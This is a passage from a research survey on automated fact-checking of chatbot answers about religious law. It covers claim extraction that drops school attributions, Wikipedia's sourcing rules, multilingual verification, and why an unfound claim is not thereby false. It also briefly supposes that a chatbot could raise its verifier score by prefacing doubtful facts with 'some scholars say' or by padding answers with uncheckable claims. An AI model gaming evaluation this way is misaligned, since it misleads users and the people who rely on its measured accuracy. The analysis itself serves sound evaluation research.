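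Metropolitansky and Larson ran it on 49,791 claims that four extractors had taken from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Depending on the extractor and search engine, the short and full versions got different verdicts for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. For another 7% to 10%, both versions were supported, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. So roughly a fifth of claims had lost context that mattered, even with fairly careful extractors. The answers covered a wide range of topics, and the figures include every sort of missing context, so the share due to lost attributions is unknown.

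The test also has two limitations that matter for small schools. It builds the full version from only the question and the five preceding sentences, so a school named earlier is missing from both versions. It also counts a claim as fine when the search finds no support for either version, which happened for 8% to 11% of claims. For example, if the search finds nothing on an Ibadi ruling with or without the school's name, the test records no problem.

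### Claims that keep too much

The evidence has to confirm every detail added to a claim. Gunjal and Durrett therefore also ask for minimality, which means choosing, among the rewrites that make a claim clear, the one that the most documents fully support. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough, and adding her date of birth would rule out every page that omits it. To see how often rewriting overloads a claim, they generated articles that supported a claim's main point but left out one of the added details. After manual checks, they judged between 1.7% and 9.6% of claims to be overloaded, depending on the rewriting prompt.

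Unnecessary details are harder to identify in rulings. The sentence "In the Shafi'i school, as al-Nawawi explains, worshippers may combine the two prayers if rain is falling when each begins" includes a school, a jurist and a condition. The claim can usually omit the jurist, but it must keep the school and the condition, even if that means fewer pages confirm the whole sentence.

Wanner and colleagues try to avoid the problem by giving the judge both the short and long versions of a claim and asking it to verify only the short one, with the long one as context. This worked for the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The rewriting step had given him another wrestler's real name, which made the long claim false, but the judge still accepted the short claim that he began a wrestling career. With a religious ruling, however, the judge could treat "in the Shafi'i school" as background to set aside,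 and so check only the bare ruling. Wanner and colleagues tested only biographies and state that the method is not meant for debatable claims such as opinions.

A judge may not check the name even when the claim keeps it. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) reports that a model accepted some answers with a wrong name or attribution, such as one that named the wrong prophet. These answers were often fluent and relevant to the question. A judge could similarly overlook the school's name and accept "Hanafis permit combining sunset and night" based on a Maliki page that describes the practice as permitted.

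A verifier can also confirm who said something without checking whether it is true. That is usually the right check for a ruling. But in "A preacher says that this vaccine contains pork gelatine", the content can be checked too, because a laboratory can test the vaccine. If the verifier checks only the attribution, a chatbot can raise its score by putting "some scholars say" in front of doubtful facts, since a web search will nearly always find somebody who says so. Verifiers should check the attribution for rulings, and both the attribution and the content for factual claims. None of the extractors described here distinguishes between the two.

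### Filters that discard opinions

Like VeriScore, Claimify removes opinions and advice before checking claims. Its instructions give "Technological progress should be inclusive" as a sentence to discard and "Jane emphasizes the importance of collaboration and perseverance" as one to keep. By the same logic, Claimify should keep "Hanafis hold that rain is no reason to combine prayers" and discard "Worshippers should not combine prayers because of rain."

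That is defensible for a sentence that makes only a normative claim, but it causes a problem when the school's name is elsewhere in the answer. Claimify filters sentences before it rewrites them. The filter receives five sentences of context on either side, but a bullet point far below its heading can still look like advice. If it does, the verifier never checks the ruling. In the swapped paragraph above, no false statement about the Hanafis or Shafi'is would reach the judge, and the answer's score would depend on whatever else it contained, such as dates and biographical details.

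Claimify also discards a sentence if it cannot determine which statements an attribution covers. One example begins "According to CNN" and makes two statements about solar power, the second of which could be CNN's or the writer's. Such sentences are common in legal writing: "According to the Shafi'is, worshippers may combine the prayers, and the rain must be falling when each begins." Discarding the sentence is safer than guessing, but it also removes the part whose attribution is clear.

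Filters differ widely in strictness. When compared with human labels for Copilot's answers, VeriScore extracted nothing from 32% of the sentences that contained a factual claim, and Claimify extracted nothing from 6%. SAFE missed fewer than 1% of these sentences but extracted claims from 93% of those that contained none. SAFE would therefore probably send most bare rulings to the judge, while VeriScore would skip many of them. The annotators' guidelines class "You should do X" as unverifiable, so discarding a bare ruling is scored as correct. The scores don't measure how many attributed rulings a filter loses.

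### What has been measured

No study appears to have measured attribution loss in religious or ethical text. The closest measurement is by Tran and colleagues, who checked whether claims keep the original sentence's reporting verbs. Their prompt tells the model to keep these verbs, and the retention rate was between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on how they checked. This suggests that a plain instruction solves much of the problem. But the sentences came from news, Wikipedia and social-media-style text, where the usual reporting verbs are "said" and "announced". The lower figures rely on a 27-entry word list that omits "hold", "permit" and "according to".

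Their separate measure for names would miss the rain-prayer problem because it counts a name as preserved if it appears in any one claim. If the claims were "The Shafi'i school is a school of Islamic law" and eight rulings that don't mention the school, the measure would still count the school's name as preserved.

Entailment tests, which check whether each claim follows from the original text, should in principle catch a dropped attribution. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, 99% of the claims from VeriScore and Claimify followed from their source, as did 97% of the claims from SAFE. But if only a few sentences in a hundred carry an attribution, a 1% error rate could still mean that a large share of the attributions are gone. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) trained a model to do this kind of check automatically. Its negative examples were claims taken from other parts of the source material,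 so the training did not target claims that differ from the original only in a missing "according to".

Studies of Islamic questions, such as the school-by-school test by Atif and colleagues, judge whole answers. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) rates chatbots from 1 to 5 on qualities such as consistency in jurisprudence and handling of uncertainty, with Gemini and Claude scoring highest. Both studies grade answers with the school's name still in place, so neither measures how often an extractor would remove it.

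## What English Wikipedia and web search contain on minority schools

Even when a claim keeps its school's name, a verifier must find a page that supports it. "Ibadis do not say 'amin' after the opening chapter of the Quran in prayer" is correct, and a verifier would probably confirm it, because English introductions to the Ibadi school often mention the custom as a difference from most Sunnis. An Ibadi ruling on a detail of a partnership contract is equally part of the school's law but may appear only in Arabic manuals. Coverage, the probability that the search finds support for a correct claim, can therefore vary within a school as well as between schools.

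### From a ruling to a search result

A search can return a school's own statement of a ruling only if five conditions hold:

1. Somebody wrote the ruling down.
2. Somebody converted the page into digital text, since a search cannot match words in a photograph.
3. The text is in a place that the search reaches.
4. Its language and spelling match the query.
5. It ranks high enough for the judge to read it.

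Let p₁ be the probability of the first condition, and let each later p be the probability of that condition given that the earlier ones hold. Then

coverage = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Because the factors are multiplied together, a modest loss in each can greatly reduce coverage. If every p is 0.98, coverage is 0.90. If every p is 0.9, it is 0.59, and at 0.8 it is 0.33. These numbers are invented for illustration. A better search engine improves only the last two factors, so it may help a small school less than the engine's designers expect.

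The first condition can fail even for a living tradition. Ethiopian Jews passed on much of their religious law orally, through their priests, and scholars and rabbis from the community have written much of it down in books only in recent decades.

Many manuscripts of the Zaydi school fail the second condition. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the Hill Museum & Manuscript Library in Minnesota have put photographs of them online, but a search engine can match only the catalogue entry until software converts the images to text. Such software makes mistakes, some of which could credit a view to the wrong person. Older Cairo editions of Arabic legal works often print a second book in the margin, so a program could run two jurists' sentences together. In Hebrew, the usual short names of Maimonides (Rambam) and Nahmanides (Ramban) differ only in their last letter, so misreading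 that letter could swap the two.

Text can also be somewhere the verifier doesn't search. Bar-Ilan University in Israel maintains a large searchable database of responsa, rabbis' written answers to legal questions, but full access requires a subscription. Al-Maktaba al-Shamela, a library of Arabic books, is free to use, but most of its books are Sunni.

Language is probably the largest obstacle for a verifier that searches in English. Ovadia Yosef, a leading Sephardi authority of the twentieth century, wrote many volumes of responsa in Hebrew, and most of them have no published English translation. English spellings also vary. Some sites call the foods that Ashkenazi custom forbids at Passover "kitniyot", and others call them "kitniyos".

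The last condition depends on competing pages. A query about an Ibadi ruling on prayer shares most of its words with thousands of Sunni pages, and VeriScore's judge receives at most ten snippets.

A verifier can avoid most of these obstacles if a historian has described the ruling in an English book or article, because it then doesn't need the Arabic manual. Schools that English-speaking scholars have studied should therefore have better coverage than one would expect from their size. Wikipedia relies heavily on such books and articles, and its rules determine how much of their content its articles include.

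### Wikipedia's rules on sources and weight

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so editors settle disagreements by pointing to sources. In April 2024, Wikipedia's verifiability policy required a reliable source to have published a fact before an editor could add it, even if the editor knew it was true. This requirement is meant to let readers check that nobody made the information up. It should keep out many fabricated rulings, but it also keeps out a genuine ruling that an imam explained only in an unpublished lesson, and it rules out most personal websites and blogs as sources.

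Two exceptions matter to small communities. An established scholar's blog may count as a source if independent publishers have published the scholar's earlier work in the field. A community's own website may count as a source about the community, as long as the claim isn't exceptional or about anyone else. The article also can't rely mainly on such pages. An Ibadi organisation's website could support a sentence on what its members believe, but not a whole article on Ibadi law.

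Wikipedia policy lets editors cite books in Arabic or Hebrew, but they should prefer English sources of equal quality and relevance, and avoid relying on machine translation in contentious articles. They also should not reject a source because it is expensive or hard to obtain. A verifier may therefore get information from a printed book that no search engine has indexed, through an article that cites the book.

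The rule on weight affects minority schools most. Articles must represent majority and significant-minority views in rough proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, and may omit the views of tiny minorities except in articles devoted to them. Without such a rule, a few determined editors could give the flat-earth theory as much space as geology. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and has become one of its critics, compares his January 2002 draft, in which he asked editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute", with newer wording that calls for proportionate coverage of all significant views published in reliable sources.

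Wikipedia allots space to views by their prominence in publications, so a school with many followers and few books can receive little. The policy doesn't set a number for a "tiny" minority. A school with its own jurists and literature ought to count as a significant minority, but a general article on Islamic prayer has little room for each of that school's rulings. The Ibadi school's rulings, for example, may appear only in the article on that school. That is reasonable for human readers, who can follow a link, but FActScore uses only the page on the text's subject.

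Wikipedia treats scripture as a primary source and asks editors to base articles largely on secondary sources, which discuss or analyse the primary ones. This makes sense for religious law because jurists can disagree about what a source implies. They drew opposite conclusions from Muhammad's prayer for the absent Najashi, so an editor who inferred a ruling directly from that report would be taking a side. But the rule also makes it difficult to describe a school whose manuals survive but that few modern scholars have written about.

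A claim needs several high-quality sources under a further provision if it contradicts "the prevailing view within the relevant community". An Ibadi ruling may be the prevailing view among Ibadis but contradict the prevailing view among Muslims as a whole, and the policy leaves editors to decide which community is relevant. Editors can avoid most of this difficulty by naming the school in the sentence that states the ruling.

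Under the policy, editors should name who holds a view when sources disagree. Wikipedia's essay *Describe a religion*, which is non-binding advice from contributors, applies the same idea to doctrine and recommends the form "Group X believes doctrine Y". Where editors follow it, articles attribute doctrines to the groups that hold them, so a verifier can check a claim that still names the school. If the extractor has dropped the name, the verifier looks for an unattributed ruling, which a carefully written article won't contain.

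Editors can also agree to leave out verifiable material. They may have omitted a claim to keep an article short, so a failed search is limited evidence that the claim lacks support.

### The same claims with different sources

In *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2022) isolated the effect of the knowledge source by changing only the collection that a claim-checking program searched. The program could answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on three of their six sets of claims.

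| Collection searched | Claims based on Wikipedia | Scientific claims | Claims based on search-engine queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 38 | 14 |
| Wikipedia | 74 | 39 | 38 |
| Scientific abstracts | 47 | 60 | 31 |
| Google results | 72 | 50 | 61 |
| All collections together | 75 | 59 | 54 |

On scientific claims, searching Wikipedia was only one point better than not searching at all. Wikipedia was at a slight disadvantage because the collection held only the 2017 versions of article introductions. Still, the same program reached 60% with scientific abstracts, without any training on scientific claims. The details of religious law, like those of science, are in specialist literature, so a collection of a school's own manuals might bring a similar gain, though none of the six sets tests this.

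Most of the program's errors were "not enough info" verdicts on claims that were true or false, and it rarely labeled a true claim false or a false claim true. Stammbach and colleagues find this reassuring, since a program without the right evidence at least marks the claim as undecided. A verifier with only two labels cannot do this.

Searching all the collections at once doesn't reliably beat searching the best single one, as the last row shows. In one example, the program correctly refuted a claim about kidney transplants when it had only scientific abstracts. With all the collections available, Google results about related treatments displaced the decisive abstract from the five sentences that the program reads, and the verdict became "not enough info". Pages on the large Sunni schools could displace an Ibadi manual in the same way.

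The program's confidence scores for its evidence were a better guide. For each set of claims, Stammbach and colleagues picked the collection with the highest average score, which matched the best single collection on five of the six sets. Choosing separately for each claim worked less well, partly because the program then gave firm verdicts on claims it should have left undecided. A designer could use the average score to look for a suitable collection for each school without first labelling any rulings, though a score learned from Wikipedia sentences may not transfer to legal texts.

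*Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) rechecked biographies of 157 people that FActScore's annotators had already checked, replacing the English Wikipedia article as the source with a machine translation of the article in another language. The error in the resulting scores was close to zero with English, small with French, Spanish and German, and larger with Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Korean. It fell steadily as the articles got longer. Even in a second sample, of people with unusually long Arabic articles, the Arabic articles averaged about 2,800 words after translation, compared with 5,600 for the English ones.

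With the Asian-language articles pooled, the error was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than with any one of them alone. With all the non-English articles pooled, it was close to zero. Every added article was about the right person, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the one for pooled collections. A verifier might get the same benefit by adding several sources on one school, without the crowding that comes from adding everything.

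The design favours English in one respect, because FActScore's annotators had used English Wikipedia to label the claims. A correct fact that appeared only in the Arabic article therefore counted as an error for Arabic Wikipedia, so the experiment measures how well other editions reproduce the English one. If Arabic writers describe a school in more detail than English writers do, Arabic Wikipedia would score lower on that school despite being the longer and better source.

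In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had six models write biographies of 485 people in 19 languages. They scored each biography twice, once in English translation against English Wikipedia and once in the original language against that language's Wikipedia.

| Languages | Score against English Wikipedia | Score against Wikipedia in the same language |
|---|---|---|
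| English | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Chinese | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource, such as Arabic and Hindi | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource, such as Tamil and Swahili | 47.6% | 44.4% |

The two set-ups should be almost identical for English, so the 1.5-point difference gives a rough idea of the noise. The 13.5-point drop for the language group that includes Arabic is much larger. Shorter articles explain some of it, but the judge was also working in other languages. The judge, Mistral 7B, is a small model that often translated claims into English without being told to. Chataigner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two causes.

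### Searching in the original language

Keeping everything in English would fail where no English page states the ruling, even though these results seem to favor it. An Arabic query can retrieve an Arabic manual, and a verifier that judges Arabic poorly is still more useful than a better one with no source text. However, searching in the original language improves one factor in the coverage formula and introduces errors of its own.

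The judge may misread good evidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave models the relevant fact-checking article, minus any sentences that revealed the verdict, so they didn't have to retrieve evidence. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 80% of false English claims as refuted, 25% of Greek ones and 18% of Romanian ones. When the claims were machine-translated into English, the Greek figure rose to 64% and the Romanian one to 51%. Qwen 2.5 7B gained less, from 47% to 51% on Greek and from 34% to 43% on Romanian.

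The claims differed between languages, so some of the gap with English may come from harder claims. The effect of translation is better evidence because it compares the same claims before and after translation. Both models are small and date from 2024, and current models should do much better. A more serious limit for religious rulings is that Shah scored only false claims, so the results don't measure how often a judge working in Greek rejects true ones.

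Other work also finds an advantage for English. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, reports that translating prompts into English often gave more accurate verdicts than using the originals, even when the claims involved sources in other languages. *Better To Ask in English?* (Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues, 2025) tested models without search on questions about India in English and 19 Indian languages, and most models did better in English. GPT-4o, the strongest model for which the paper reports scores by language, was an exception, averaging 4.32 out of 5 for accuracy in Hindi and 4.24 in English. The disadvantage may be shrinking for widely spoken languages as models improve.

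Translation works less well as a source of training data. *FactNet* (2026) compares two verifiers with the same design on seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. One was trained on original claims in ten other languages, and the other on machine translations of those claims into the test language. The first did better in all seven. On Arabic, it had a macro F1, an average that gives every verdict label equal weight, of 0.437 against 0.351 for the second, though both scores are low.

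The harm done by translating a text for fact-checking depends on the text. When Shafayat and colleagues translated biographies out of English and back, the average score moved by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Biographies mostly consist of names, dates and jobs, which translate easily. Google Translate caused larger errors than GPT-3.5, and the team had avoided it because it sometimes changed a person's gender partway through a biography.

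Legal terms are harder. Hanafi jurists divide disliked acts into two classes, *makruh tanzihi*, which is better avoided, and *makruh tahrimi*, which is close to forbidden. An English translation may use "disliked" for both. The verifier would then find a fluent passage that supports the wrong claim, with no sign that the translation had merged the two classes.

Wrong details in the evidence may do more damage than missing passages. Shah also altered the English evidence. Deleting 40% of the sentences most relevant to the claim lowered Llama's accuracy from 80% to 56%, while changing details in the same share of sentences lowered it to 22%. A better judge wouldn't fully solve this, because the model was largely following the evidence it was given, as a judge should. Keeping the original passage beside its translation would at least let a judge who reads both languages notice where they differ.

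### Counting what is there

None of these experiments measured how much of any religious tradition's law a verifier can find. Counts in other fields suggest what such a measurement could look like. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) started from 426,449 rivers in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. About 10% had an English Wikipedia page, and 4% had one that editors hadn't marked as a stub (a page that is too short and incomplete). For Chinese Wikipedia, the figures were about 3% and 0.7%.

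They then left rivers whose pages were stubs out of their benchmark, because a page of one or two sentences gives a verifier almost nothing to check against. Chataigner and colleagues likewise chose only people with a Wikipedia page in all 19 languages. Both choices are sensible for testing what models know, but they remove the subjects with the worst coverage. Accuracy on such benchmarks is therefore little evidence of how well a verifier judges a school with a stub or no page.

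Braslavski and colleagues also collected the pages that link to each river's page, to improve coverage of obscure rivers. The same step could help with religious law, since a school's ruling may be in an article on prayer times that links to the school's page.

Most available figures on religion on Wikipedia don't measure how its articles cover religions. A 2025 copy of Wikipedia's essay on describing a religion lists how many editors have declared a religion on their user pages: 1,902 Christians, 914 Muslims, 473 Jews, 256 Buddhists and 222 Hindus. It also lists 587 "Pastafarians", followers of a parody religion, more than the Buddhists and Hindus combined. These declarations are voluntary, and the counts don't show what the editors wrote.

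A count for religious law would have to start with rulings from the manuals that a school's own jurists use, and record at which of the five conditions each ruling fails. Starting from Wikipedia or a web search would be easier, but it would leave out every ruling that fails one of the first three conditions.

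## Why a claim that was not found is not thereby false

When a search finds no support for an Ibadi ruling, the ruling may be false, or the search may have missed the support. Jewish jurists have argued about a similar problem. The *Shulchan Aruch*, Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, lets women slaughter animals for kosher meat. An earlier work, the *Agur*, says that by custom women outside the Land of Israel did not slaughter, and that its author had never seen a custom of women doing so. According to a summary on dafyomi.co.il, a site for Talmud study, Karo answered that not having seen something is no proof. A later authority, the Shach, held that not having seen a custom does count as proof that there is none.

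The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A well-travelled rabbi would probably have noticed women working as slaughterers, but he could easily have missed something people did at home. A failed search counts more strongly against a claim the more likely the search was to succeed if the claim is true. That probability is the search's coverage.

### When a failed search counts against a claim

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. It needs three numbers:

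- p, the probability that the claim is true before anyone searches;
- c, the coverage;
- f, the probability that the search finds apparent support for the claim although it is false, for instance because the judge misreads a passage.

A search fails with probability 1 − c if the claim is true and 1 − f if it is false. The probability that a claim is true and the search fails is therefore p(1 − c), and the probability that it is false and the search fails is (1 − p)(1 − f). After a failed search, the probability that the claim is true is

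p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true, and f is 0.02. The search finds nothing for 196 of the 200 false claims. With coverage of 0.95, it also misses 40 true ones, so a claim that was not found is probably false, with a 40/236 (about 0.17) chance of being true. If coverage is only 0.30, the search misses 560 true claims, and a claim that was not found is probably true, with a probability of 560/756, or about 0.74. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative.

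| Coverage | Probability of truth after a failed search, if p = 0.8 | The same, if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The right-hand column matters because chatbots may know less about some schools than about others, as the test by Atif and colleagues suggests. If p is 0.4 and coverage is 0.30, a claim that the search didn't find is probably false, but mainly because it was probably false before the search. The failed search only lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.40 to 0.32.

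A failed search is nearly always some evidence against a claim, because it lowers the probability of truth whenever c is larger than f. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore not strictly correct. Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, measures the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, here (1 − c) / (1 − f). A failed search multiplies the odds of truth by this ratio. With coverage of 0.95 it cuts the odds to about a twentieth, and with coverage of 0.30 to about seven tenths. If c and f are equal, the odds don't change. Sober also discusses a fishing net whose holes are too wide to catch small fish. An empty net of that kind is no evidence about whether small fish are present.

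Repeated searches add less evidence when they are likely to miss the same sources. Five independent failed searches, each with coverage of 0.30, would lower a probability of 0.8 to 0.43. But five English queries that all miss the same untranslated Arabic manual are not independent, so c has to be the coverage of all the queries together.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of coverage for ordinary facts. Annotators checked 500 claims from language models' long answers on topics in Wikipedia. For 15.4% of the claims, they found relevant Wikipedia evidence that the automatic retrieval had missed, and they could not verify another 5% anywhere in Wikipedia. These figures don't translate directly into c, since some of the claims were presumably false. The questions also came from good articles on fairly prominent subjects, so coverage of a small school's rulings is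 probably lower.

### Complete and incomplete sources

Coverage can be close to 1 if the source is complete. Under a closed-world assumption, database designers treat everything missing from a database as false, which suits an airline's passenger list. Under an open-world assumption, they treat whatever is missing as unknown. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) illustrates this with a database of 500 songs by Bob Dylan, where the answer to whether he wrote the anthem of Vanuatu should be "don't know" unless the database names another composer. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes settings in between, called partial-closed, in which designers treat some parts of the database as complete and leave the rest open.

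In religious law, a verifier should treat some sources as complete and others as incomplete. The Quran is a fixed text, so a verifier with the full Arabic can conclude that a sentence is not in it. A collection of fatwa websites may omit rulings, so failing to find one there doesn't show that no scholar has issued it. Even a complete source may not answer the question being asked. A full index of a Hanafi manual shows whether that manual contains a ruling, but not whether Shafi'is hold it.

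Language models often answer "no" when the evidence only supports "unknown". *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,500 pairs of items on subjects such as student records and legal rules. Both items in a pair ask the same question about the same facts, which never mention the thing asked about. The right answer is "no" in one item, where the evidence covers the question's full scope, and "unknown" in the other, where the evidence is partial or covers something narrower. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" to 37% of the "unknown" items, Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41% and Gemma-4-12B to 76%.

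An explicit rule lowered these rates to 27%, 13% and 45%. Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt lowered the rates further, but Qwen then failed to answer "no" in 31% of the cases where "no" was justified, up from 13%. The models did worst when only the type of source implied that the evidence was partial. A verifier's judge often faces this situation, because search snippets rarely come with a notice that they are a sample. All three models are fairly small, and the strongest current models may do better.

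### Where "not found" turns into "false"

The confusion between unfound and false claims is most visible in the labels a dataset uses. *HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) presents about 26,000 claims that can be checked only by combining facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. Jiang and colleagues first asked crowd workers to label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and kept it only if at least three of five workers agreed. When another annotator labelled a sample of 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched the majority's. Jiang and colleagues then merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not-supported", and the match rose to 90%.

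One example shows why people disagreed. The claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence describes a 2010 film by an English director. The evidence does not refute the claim, because Bale could have made another film that year, but "English" can seem to contradict "American". A judge would make the same mistake if it treated a Hanafi page as refuting a claim about the Shafi'i school.

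The merger was reasonable for HoVer, which mainly tests retrieval. Some of the rise in agreement to 90% is automatic, though, because annotators with two labels have fewer ways to disagree than annotators with three. Song and colleagues later merged the same verdicts in VeriScore for a different reason: contradictions were rare.

A third label, "not enough information", helps only if the verifier can recognise when to use it. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained verifiers on scientific claims and varied only the evidence in the "not enough information" examples. A verifier trained with empty evidence fields labelled empty fields perfectly, but it never chose "not enough information" on 54 harder examples, in which the passages were related to the claim but didn't settle it. Verifiers trained on related passages labelled up to 69% of those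 harder examples correctly.

The harder examples resemble religious searches, because a query about a Shafi'i ruling will usually return something about prayer. But the verifier trained on empty fields mostly called the unsettled claims supported, so this weakness can help false claims as well as harm true ones. Most of the models Qiu and colleagues trained were small and of an older type. Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, handled the harder examples well until they trained it on empty fields too.

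A score can treat claims that were not found the same as refuted claims, even when the labels distinguish them. Suppose two answers contain ten claims each, and the evidence supports eight in both. The search finds nothing on the other two claims in the first answer, and finds evidence against the other two in the second. Precision is 0.8 for both. But if 80% of claims are true, and the search finds 30% of true claims and 2% of false ones, each claim that was not found has a 0.74 probability of being true. Assuming the other verdicts are right, the first answer contains about 9.5 correct claims on average and the second contains 8.

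Finally, researchers may call the combined total a hallucination rate. Bang and colleagues count both incorrect and unverifiable answers as hallucinations. This makes sense for their short questions, because they wrote each one from a Wikipedia section that contains the answer. The rule is harder to defend for claims in long answers, where they also apply it. By their definition, a controversial statement is not a hallucination if the model's training data contains evidence for it. A Shafi'i ruling that a model learned from an Arabic website would not be a hallucination, but their Wikipedia-only check could count it as one.

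*The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) defines hallucination to include statements that a capable human expert judges "unverified." This disadvantages small schools less than it might seem to, since a Shafi'i scholar may be able to confirm a ruling that a search misses. The grading rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) do not treat a claim's absence from the reference answer as a contradiction. Two hallucination rates are comparable only if unverified claims were counted the same way in both.

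### LLMpedia's separate verdicts

For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked samples against Wikipedia and selected websites. Under their instructions, which state that "absence of mention is not contradiction", the judge may choose "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If the judge chooses "refuted" but explains that the evidence "does not mention" the matter, a program changes the verdict to "insufficient", as happened with 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

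The program also logs each change, which is useful because the final label alone doesn't show whether it came from the judge or a rule. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) likewise separates cases where the judge withholds a verdict from cases where a rule overrides the judge.

These are the results for a random sample of 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini, as average percentages of an article's claims:

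| Subjects | Evidence | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a Wikipedia article | Wikipedia | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| Without one | Selected websites | 57.6 | 0.6 | 41.8 |

The same verdicts on the subjects in Wikipedia could give GPT-5-mini a hallucination rate of about 32% if a report merged the last two columns, or a precision of 97% if it left out the insufficient claims.

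The difference between topics is more relevant to minority schools. In articles by the model DeepSeek-V3, the judge refuted 2.3% of claims on the US civil rights movement and the same share on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. It found the evidence insufficient for 17.4% of claims on civil rights and 24.8% on Dutch colonisation, which Wikipedia covers less well. If "refuted" and "insufficient evidence" were merged into one label, the model would look less truthful on Dutch colonisation despite the same refutation rate.

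Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the unverifiable claims reflect poor coverage, not hallucination, but their data don't establish this. If Wikipedia doesn't mention a matter, it can't contradict an invented claim about it, so one would expect a low refuted rate whether the claims are true or invented. They also searched only for the subject's name, which misses facts on other pages. It is still unknown how many of the unverifiable claims are true.

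The rule about silence doesn't fully solve the judge's problem either. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 for each label. The annotator agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts but only 82% of the "refuted" ones, and would have chosen "refuted" 24 times in all, compared with the judge's 33.

### A pilot on Islamic essays

Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, come closest to testing this on religious text. They took 50 titles from blogs by Islamic scholars, on law, theology, conduct, and the study of the Quran and hadith. GPT-4o and two Islam-focused systems, Ansari AI and Fanar, each wrote an essay on every title. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 model then checked the references in the 150 essays with a Quran lookup tool and web search. It marked each reference as confirmed, partially confirmed, unverified or refuted,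 and deducted points for all but the confirmed ones.

On citations, GPT-4o scored 3.38 out of 5, Ansari AI 3.32 and Fanar 1.82. These scores don't measure how much the systems invented, because the deductions cover very different faults. The published examples include:

- **A wrong verse number.** An essay cited "There is no compulsion in religion" as verse 2:62 of the Quran. The agent found it at 2:256 and marked the reference as refuted, which is clearly right.
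- **A ruling that a web page doesn't mention.** An essay claimed that people must decide before the month of Dhul-Hijja begins if they want to offer the animal sacrifice of that month. The agent marked this as refuted, citing a web article that states no such requirement. Its conclusion may be correct, but the silence of one article can't establish what all the classical sources contain.
- **A quotation that the agent couldn't find.** It looked for a sentence attributed to the twentieth-century writer Mawdudi in common editions of two of his books, and marked it as unverified.
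- **A valid link.** The agent marked a relevant IslamOnline page as unverified because the essay listed it without using it.
- **A disputed ruling.** An essay called the sacrifice a recommended practice and not an obligation. The agent marked this as partially confirmed because Hanafis consider it obligatory, although its own comment calls the statement "incomplete rather than false".

The last example shows that a verifier can also mark down a majority position. Adding "according to most scholars" would probably have fixed it.

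This was a small pilot, and all the prompts were in English. One human evaluator reviewed the agent's output and changed nothing, which is a useful check but doesn't provide an error rate. The judge and GPT-4o also come from the same company, though the agent judged the essays blind. Mushtaq and colleagues propose using panels of three to five scholars from different schools and judges from several companies in later work. They would also need to publish how many references received each mark and how many points each mark deducts.

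### Should a cautious verifier penalise what it cannot confirm?

There is a good case for counting unconfirmed claims against a model. Language models do invent sources, and Mushtaq and colleagues cite *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court case that exposed fabricated legal authorities. Without a penalty, a chatbot could also fill its answers with claims that nobody can check, and a precision score that leaves out such claims, like LLMpedia's 97%, would not fall.

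Treating a claim as false because it was not found mostly works for quotations from a fixed text. The dataset in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* includes 5,000 examples made by changing, adding or deleting words in Quran verses and hadith while keeping the answer fluent. A verifier with the complete Arabic text can catch an altered verse by comparing the two. If 80% of quotations are genuine, and the search finds a match for 99% of genuine quotations and 2% of false ones, a quotation with no match has only a 4% chance of being genuine.

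Coverage is lower for English quotations because translators word the same verse differently. It is also lower for a hadith with no named collection, because the verifier has to search many collections. The Mawdudi quotation is even harder to check. Mawdudi wrote mainly in Urdu and published far more than two books, so the sentence could be a genuine translation.

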